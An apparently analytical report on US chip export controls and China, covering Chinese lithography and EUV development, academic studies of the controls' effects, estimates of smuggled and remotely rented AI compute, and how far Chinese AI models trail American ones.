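China's own lithography machines probably aren't ready for mass production yet. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, but nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns successive patterns. Chipmakers are testing it on simpler chips first. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls an earlier Chinese machine that attracted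 similar attention. "I have yet to hear of it being used in mass production," he told the Korea Herald (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

Foreign parts limit how many machines China can build. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and blames supplier delays for holding output to about five machines. The lenses reportedly come from Zeiss (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but sources thought Yuliangsheng could have obtained the lenses second-hand. If so, the supply of used lenses limits production until a Chinese company can make its own.

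Huawei is trying to fill these gaps. Its venture arm, Habo, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and in Beijing RSLaser, which makes light sources. A Huawei-backed fund has also invested in Zhiqi. Huawei also tests the lithography machines on its own production lines, so the engineers can see how a part performs in use without first persuading an outside customer to try it.

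### The distance to EUV

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, with Huawei coordinating and SMEE assembling the system. In early 2025 they completed a prototype in Shenzhen that generates EUV light, but Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic.

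Chinese EUV light sources are still far too weak. ASML's production machines generate about 600 watts of EUV light, while a team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Each exposure needs a certain amount of light, so a machine with that source could expose roughly a fortieth as many wafers an hour as ASML's.

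Langdao Silex says that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese and that it could commercialise its EUV light source in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes the source as still years away from being viable. A finished source would be only one part of a lithography machine, and the experts Jo consulted doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade.

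Ahn also thinks Beijing may intend some of the announcements to persuade Washington that the controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, says that state-backed projects have to show results and that publicity helps them raise money.

### What a 2007 rule did to Chinese research

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an earlier American control led Chinese companies to innovate. In June 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product codes, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products BIS dropped,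 and follows both groups until 2013.

| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The affected firms could not fully replace American goods with other imports, and they spent more on research. Private firms accounted for most of the response. Imports of the controlled goods had risen slightly before 2007, which Liu and colleagues think may be because buyers anticipated the controls. A draft of the controls had given buyers nearly a year's warning.

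Chinese companies that supplied the same kinds of goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 361 per cent, while their other applications barely changed. These suppliers are the study's closest equivalent to today's Chinese toolmakers.

The rise looks smaller in absolute terms. Applications rose by 0.07 per company a year, from about 0.02, so a group of 100 suppliers went from two relevant applications a year to about nine. The economists also had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that became a supplier because it had innovated would therefore count as affected by the rule, which would exaggerate the rule's effect.

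Another weakness of the comparison is that BIS kept the goods with the greatest military value and dropped others that China could more easily buy elsewhere. If Beijing was already directing research money towards militarily useful technology, the affected firms would have outpaced the others even without the rule. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on their size, growth and earlier research, the increases in patenting remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not.

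Patents are also an imperfect measure of capability. The economists checked that patent applications that were later granted rose too, which makes simple copying less likely. But a granted patent shows that an idea is new, and a lithography company mostly needs to make known ideas work together at high speed and with tiny errors. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research made firms more productive or gave China a lasting technological gain. The average across 59 very different product codes is also weak evidence about a machine as difficult to build as an EUV scanner.

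### What happens to listed companies and their suppliers

A company that loses foreign suppliers may want to do more research but have less money for it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. After companies were added to the list, their revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, their employment 33 per cent lower and their total assets 36 per cent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only companies added before 2020.

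Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, found no significant change in the companies' solvency. But the study could have missed companies that failed, because it includes only those that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after being put on the list. Of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list, 149 had enough data.

The losses may also be overstated, because the researchers could not see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new, unlisted one, as Huawei-linked chipmakers appear to have done with their tool purchases. The researchers also did not measure innovation, and their study excludes country-wide controls on chips and tools.

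Some of the lost trade evidently went to Chinese suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, traced customer relationships through company filings, press releases and news reports. After the United States listed a Chinese company, it formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Its existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more. The study gives ASML's sales to China as an example, so the same control can help both a Chinese toolmaker and its strongest foreign competitor.

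American suppliers pulled back further than the law required. In an earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers of listed Chinese companies with American companies of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers had not been listed. The suppliers of listed companies ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to a listed company. When American suppliers pull back in this way, a Chinese toolmaker can gain customers that no American rule has cut off.

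The affected American suppliers did not find replacement customers within three years. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent around the announcements, a total loss of $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment also declined. If lower profits led the suppliers to cut research, Chinese competitors would catch up more easily, but the study does not show that the suppliers cut research. It found no significant fall in their capital investment.

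Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, has argued that the controls make American companies less profitable. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts this in its reply but argues that these companies' position relative to competitors matters more than lost sales. It sees a greater danger in foreign companies supplying China instead and helping it reach the frontier sooner. This is an argument for bringing allies into the controls, and it assumes that China can't make the goods itself.

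### A protected market or an old plan?

ASML and other critics of the controls argue that the controls give Chinese toolmakers customers that they could not otherwise win. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center in the Netherlands, told Reuters that the controls "created a business case for Chinese lithography" (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). A toolmaker improves its machines by seeing what goes wrong in a customer's factory. ASML overtook Nikon and Canon through two decades of such improvements. A chipmaker that can freely buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse machine while a Chinese toolmaker improves it.

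On the other side, CSIS points to China's 2015 roadmap for replacing imports, which came long before the controls on chipmaking tools. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a rule can create a protected market for Chinese toolmakers even without US controls. But it is expensive for chipmakers, and Beijing might not have imposed it if it had trusted foreign suppliers to keep selling.

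The timing suggests that the controls sped up China's toolmaking. In 2022, seven years after the roadmap, domestic toolmakers supplied only about 10 per cent of the chipmaking tools Chinese factories bought. Over the next three years, as the United States and its allies tightened their rules, the share rose to 35 per cent, above Beijing's target of 30 per cent. Some of that growth would have come anyway, because a new tool takes years to develop and the state was already funding the industry.

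The types of tool that gained share are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Chinese companies gained share in tools for making chips, which the controls cover, and lost it in tools for packaging and testing them, which the controls mostly leave alone. But the AI boom has increased demand for packaging and testing outside China, so Chinese toolmakers could have lost world share in those tools without losing any sales. And their biggest gain was in ion implanters, which Japan had left off its 2023 list of controlled tools.

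Lithography is the hardest case for the critics to explain. It has faced the strictest controls for the longest time, and China's share of world sales is still 0.2 per cent. Seven years after the Netherlands withdrew SMIC's licence for an EUV machine, no Chinese company has one to sell. Restrictions can give chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese tools, but toolmakers still need the skills to build them.

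The controls therefore probably did most to speed up the use of tools that Chinese companies could already make or nearly make, such as etching and deposition tools. In March 2026, industry leaders including a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were arguing for consolidation, so they had reason to stress its faults.

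### What the stockpile does for Chinese toolmakers

A new toolmaker needs time and customers. A stockpile of foreign machines gives it more time, because chip factories can keep expanding while it develops its own machines. But each imported machine may also be an order the toolmaker loses.

The extra time could be valuable in lithography. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough ASML machines to keep expanding until about 2029. If Aishengna made 20 machines in 2027 and doubled its output every year, it would make 80 in 2029, close to the roughly 90 immersion machines that China bought from ASML in 2024. Doubling output two years in a row would be very fast for a company that still depends on imported parts. But without the stockpile, the memory makers might have to stop expanding long before Aishengna could supply them.

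Spare foreign machines also make it safer for a chipmaker to try a Chinese one, because it can move the work to another machine if the test fails. According to TrendForce, SMIC has bought Yuliangsheng's machines and is testing them, but still relies on ASML's for production.

But CXMT is due to be one of Aishengna's first customers, and CXMT's reserve lets it wait for a better machine. So far this has done Aishengna little harm, since it is short of parts rather than orders. Naura also has orders stretching into 2027, so an imported etching tool may only shorten its waiting list. Lost orders would do more harm late in the decade if Chinese toolmakers had expanded their factories while their customers were still using up their reserves. Beijing's rule on domestic equipment would limit the harm if Beijing enforced it for lithography.

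Stockpiling also distorts the figures people use to judge China's progress. When chipmakers finish stockpiling, they buy fewer foreign tools, so the domestic share of their purchases rises even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. China's spending on chipmaking tools reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024, then fell in 2025.

Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China rose from 25 to 35 per cent, but some of that rise may reflect chipmakers buying fewer foreign tools after the rush of 2024. AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching tools, increased its revenue by more than 30 per cent in 2025. If all Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales had grown by 30 per cent, foreign toolmakers' sales in China would have had to fall by about a fifth for the share to rise that much. If foreign sales had stayed level, Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales would have had to grow by 62 per cent.

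## How much restricted computing power reaches Chinese developers anyway?

Some Chinese AI developers already use Nvidia processors that US rules bar from export to China, so they do not have to wait for Chinese factories to make better chips. Smugglers bring some of these processors into China through third countries, in breach of US law. Others stay in data centres in places such as Malaysia and Japan, where Chinese companies rent time on them. Renting them this way was generally legal until November 2026.

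Politicians often treat chip smuggling and remote access to chips as one problem. Senator Tim Scott listed smuggling and "remote access workarounds" side by side when he opened a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). But a government needs different powers to stop each one, and the amounts of computing power involved also differ.

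### Four sources of computing power

Analysts compare chips in H100 equivalents (H100e), calculated as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source to roughly the end of 2025.

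| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Used remotely, outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Remote use is the largest source and smuggling the smallest, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. Another ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. That analyst says this estimate involves more guesswork and warns that both figures could be wrong and match only by coincidence.

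Many of the chips in the second row are only partly Chinese-made. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and many of its Ascend chips contain stockpiled TSMC dies and Korean memory.

H100 equivalents, like the American thresholds, leave out memory, so they undervalue the H20s that make up almost half of the legal purchases. Huawei's chips may perform worse than their H100-equivalent figures suggest, since few outsiders have tested whether they reach their rated speed.

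Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei implies roughly 900,000 H100e of new chips in 2026, as much as all Chinese companies had made before then. Unless remote use also nearly doubled, domestic production is now the largest source of computing power for Chinese developers.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the United States banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. The analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024.

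The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated the 2024 total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handled. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) works from both ends, because a smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. For the buying end it largely follows CNAS. For the supply end it collected 12 alleged cases, which together involve about 282,000 H100e. It then reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scaled up the result to allow for smuggling that nobody detected:

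total smuggled = detected chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 150,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 600,000. The total is about 190,000 if they detect 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers detection rates across that whole range plausible. Its middle value, about a quarter, draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

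The median estimates are 530,000 H100e when working from the supply side and 700,000 when working from the buying side. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table gives the estimates for each year in H100e.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS; range 13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (range 64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk; range 176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (range 189,000–1,289,000) |

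Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips. The estimates otherwise agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate of 240,000 by 30 per cent after American prosecutors announced a single large case.

Trade data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from customs. At the price per H100-equivalent in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling may not explain the whole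 gap, because China can record a server as Malaysian even if it arrived through Singapore.

Counts of individual shipments give much lower totals. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the total because they include only chips named in the documents.

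The estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow since then. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in the year to October 2026, so smugglers were evidently not meeting demand.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia technology to China. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one has since pleaded guilty, another has pleaded not guilty and the third is a fugitive. Super Micro says it is cooperating with the government and that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

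The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers in the alleged scheme. According to Epoch AI, the original indictment explicitly said that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but it also alleged that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers, by value, reached China.

Other cases are much smaller. Epoch AI lists an alleged diversion of about $250 million in H100s linked to a company called Aperia, and another of $140 million. A plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global indicated that 1,776 H100s had reached China.

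Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the second-largest case on Epoch AI's list. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The chips Nvidia has not seen have not necessarily gone to China, and Huang said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. But he acknowledged for the first time that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

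On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment. It alleges that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology. It also adds a fourth defendant, the head of a Chinese electronics company, who allegedly worked with Megaspeed to finance and ship Super Micro servers.

The new allegation makes it more likely that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, but it could lower the estimated total. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, which counts them as separate cases. If some of Megaspeed's missing processors were in the Super Micro servers, Epoch AI counted them twice. The two cases may still be separate, because Megaspeed reportedly bought hardware from Nvidia and another server maker. Without Megaspeed, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 to 171,000 H100e.

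### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

BIS has long treated renting out a chip as a service rather than an export, because the chip stays where it is. But the owners of many data centres abroad need a BIS licence to import the chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS can attach conditions to those licences, including conditions on who uses the chips. BIS can't do this for data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

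Chinese companies face stricter rules for owning chips abroad than for renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. The Commerce Department put this requirement in doubt in May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and confirmed only a year later that the requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips were shipped in the meantime, and that data centres may keep using the ones they have.

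### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Deals with known chip counts account for only 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for remote use. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Together these chips equal about 43,000 H100e. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also includes an allowance for unreported deals. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

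King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates an upper and a lower limit instead. The main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. King subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity that American AI developers use. This leaves an upper limit of about 9 million, which Chinese companies could reach only by renting everything on the rental market. Reported deals give a lower limit of 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

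A rented H100e is probably worth more to a developer than a smuggled one. Many smugglers sell chips by the dozen or the hundred, and Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, while a rented cluster comes installed and connected. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on distant chips, because of the delay in sending data, but delay matters mostly between the chips in a cluster and much less between the cluster and an engineer in China.

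### The November rule and the American gap

BIS used its control over chip exports to regulate remote access in a November 2026 rule. Even INF Tech's fairly small deal was more than seven times the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s.

Chinese companies were rushing to secure Nvidia capacity abroad days before the rule came out, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). A rental contract protects them less than a stockpile would. Many customers in South-East Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, but providers above the threshold need a licence by about mid-February 2027. If BIS refuses one, the contract cannot preserve a Chinese customer's access to the chips.

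The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Rogelberg's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware there under both Trump and Biden. Senator Tom Cotton asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to close this gap, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026). Cotton had reason to ask the Treasury, because BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

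Closing the gap would probably take a new law. The Remote Access Security Act would define remote access as an export, wherever the chip is. The House has passed it, but an earlier version died in the Senate. It is not among the three export-control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress is expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

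Supporters of these bills argue that banning the sale of a chip makes little sense if the buyer can rent it instead. Tan gives three arguments against the bills. First, data-centre owners abroad might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, though Chinese companies currently have few to export. Second, once the United States cuts off rentals, it can no longer use the threat of doing so. Third, American intelligence agencies can collect information about foreign customers from American cloud companies. This third argument is stronger for data centres in the United States than for those abroad, but Tan believes Chinese companies mostly avoid the American ones because of this intelligence collection.

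### Enforcement after the chips have gone

BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, according to reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Tan cites these reviews and expects that cloud companies would have to do most of the identity checks on their customers. A customer can use a shell company to hide its identity or spread its work over several data centres, so a provider may not know when a Chinese company has passed the threshold.

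It is also unclear whether the government will enforce some of its own rules. After the Sophgo affair, BIS introduced a rule that makes foundries check whose chips they are making. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the government to enforce it.

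Investigations also take years, so developers may get most of the use out of a smuggled chip before a case reaches court. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors first publicly accused the company of helping to divert chips in December 2026.

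## Have the controls slowed advanced AI development in China?

The argument for the controls is that if Chinese developers get fewer advanced chips, they have less compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Their models should then be weaker or come out later, and fewer people should use them. Any of these steps can fail, because a developer can rent chips it can't import, train a good model with less compute, or let other companies run the model on their own hardware.

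### How large is the compute gap?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share was falling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, Epoch AI calculates.

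The 5 per cent figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes both. By King's count, the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, so Chinese developers could use roughly 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, three-fifths as much as all Chinese companies combined.

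The gap in new production is wider. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Under these assumptions, which the think tank called very aggressive, Huawei's output would equal 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The 2025 production figure matches estimates by SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is lower, at 1.5 million.

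Huawei also trails Nvidia in revenue. It expects to earn about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business now brings in that much every ten days or so.

Nobody knows how much of the gap the controls caused, since American companies might have bought most of the world's AI chips anyway. But the rush for H20s and the sharp rise in the price of H200 servers showed that Chinese companies wanted more chips than they got. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

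### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier of AI capability since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. A simple version gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

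chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The analyst uses the results of many models on many tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model then gets more credit for solving a task that most others fail. To express a Chinese model's score as a gap in months, the analyst looks up when American models reached the same score.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found the model about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's comparison.

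| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

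Both models score so highly on the first two tests that those tests could not reveal a large difference between them. Developers can also tune a model for public tests, which may explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much worse on the two private ones. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, so its findings on China deserve some scrutiny. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on the science questions.

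Two months later the gap was a little smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. News stories such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated China and the United States as even in AI. Fedasiuk, who had co-written *The Lithography Loophole* in April, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

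How far K3 had caught up depends on the index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that American models had reached K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index only about a month and a half before K3 did. The gap was about five months by Epoch AI's method, though that figure rests on early test results. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

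K3 was also well behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

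The time since leading models first reached a Chinese model's current level can be much shorter than the time its developer needs to catch up with the newest models. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched for selected users in April 2026, around March 2027. That would be 11 months after its launch, more than twice K3's five-month gap. The two measures also differ for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the leading closed models on average, according to Epoch AI, but the difference in scores was eight points. The frontier gains about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's measure, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

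By mid-2026 the gap between American and Chinese models was no wider than its average since 2023, and it may have narrowed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Chinese developers therefore kept up or gained while China's share of the world's compute fell. The gap may have grown again since July, because American companies have released stronger models and Moonshot has not released a successor to K3.

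### Why a large shortage may cost only months

It seems odd that developers with so little compute are only months behind. But both chips and training methods improve so quickly that even a large shortage can cost little time. A rough formula for the delay is

delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The yearly improvement is the growth in the follower's compute multiplied by the savings from better methods. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A follower whose compute triples each year then improves ninefold a year, while one whose compute stays the same improves threefold.

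| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Delay if it triples each year | Delay if it stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 months | 8 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 15 months |
| A tenth | 13 months | 25 months |

A gap of five to eight months is about what one would expect if a leading Chinese developer had between a quarter and two-fifths of its American rival's compute. The small gap is therefore consistent with the controls having worked, but it doesn't show that they did, because a developer can have less compute for other reasons. The last column suggests that controls would harm Chinese developers much more if they stopped compute from growing than if they only lowered its level.

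Copying from the leader shortens the delay, but the formula leaves this out. It also counts all of a company's compute as available for training, though much of that compute goes to serving customers.

### Late models and scarce capacity

Moonshot's plans are the most direct evidence that compute limits Chinese models. The company expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story that cites people familiar with the matter. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3.

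These forecasts come from unnamed insiders and assume a complete cut-off, which the November rule does not impose. Moonshot is already looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The new rule can hardly explain the delay, since it took effect only on the 19th. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on answers from a stronger one, and said the new rule could now delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. In the meantime Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models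 three or four times as large. Z.ai may be less exposed to the rule than Moonshot, because it has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

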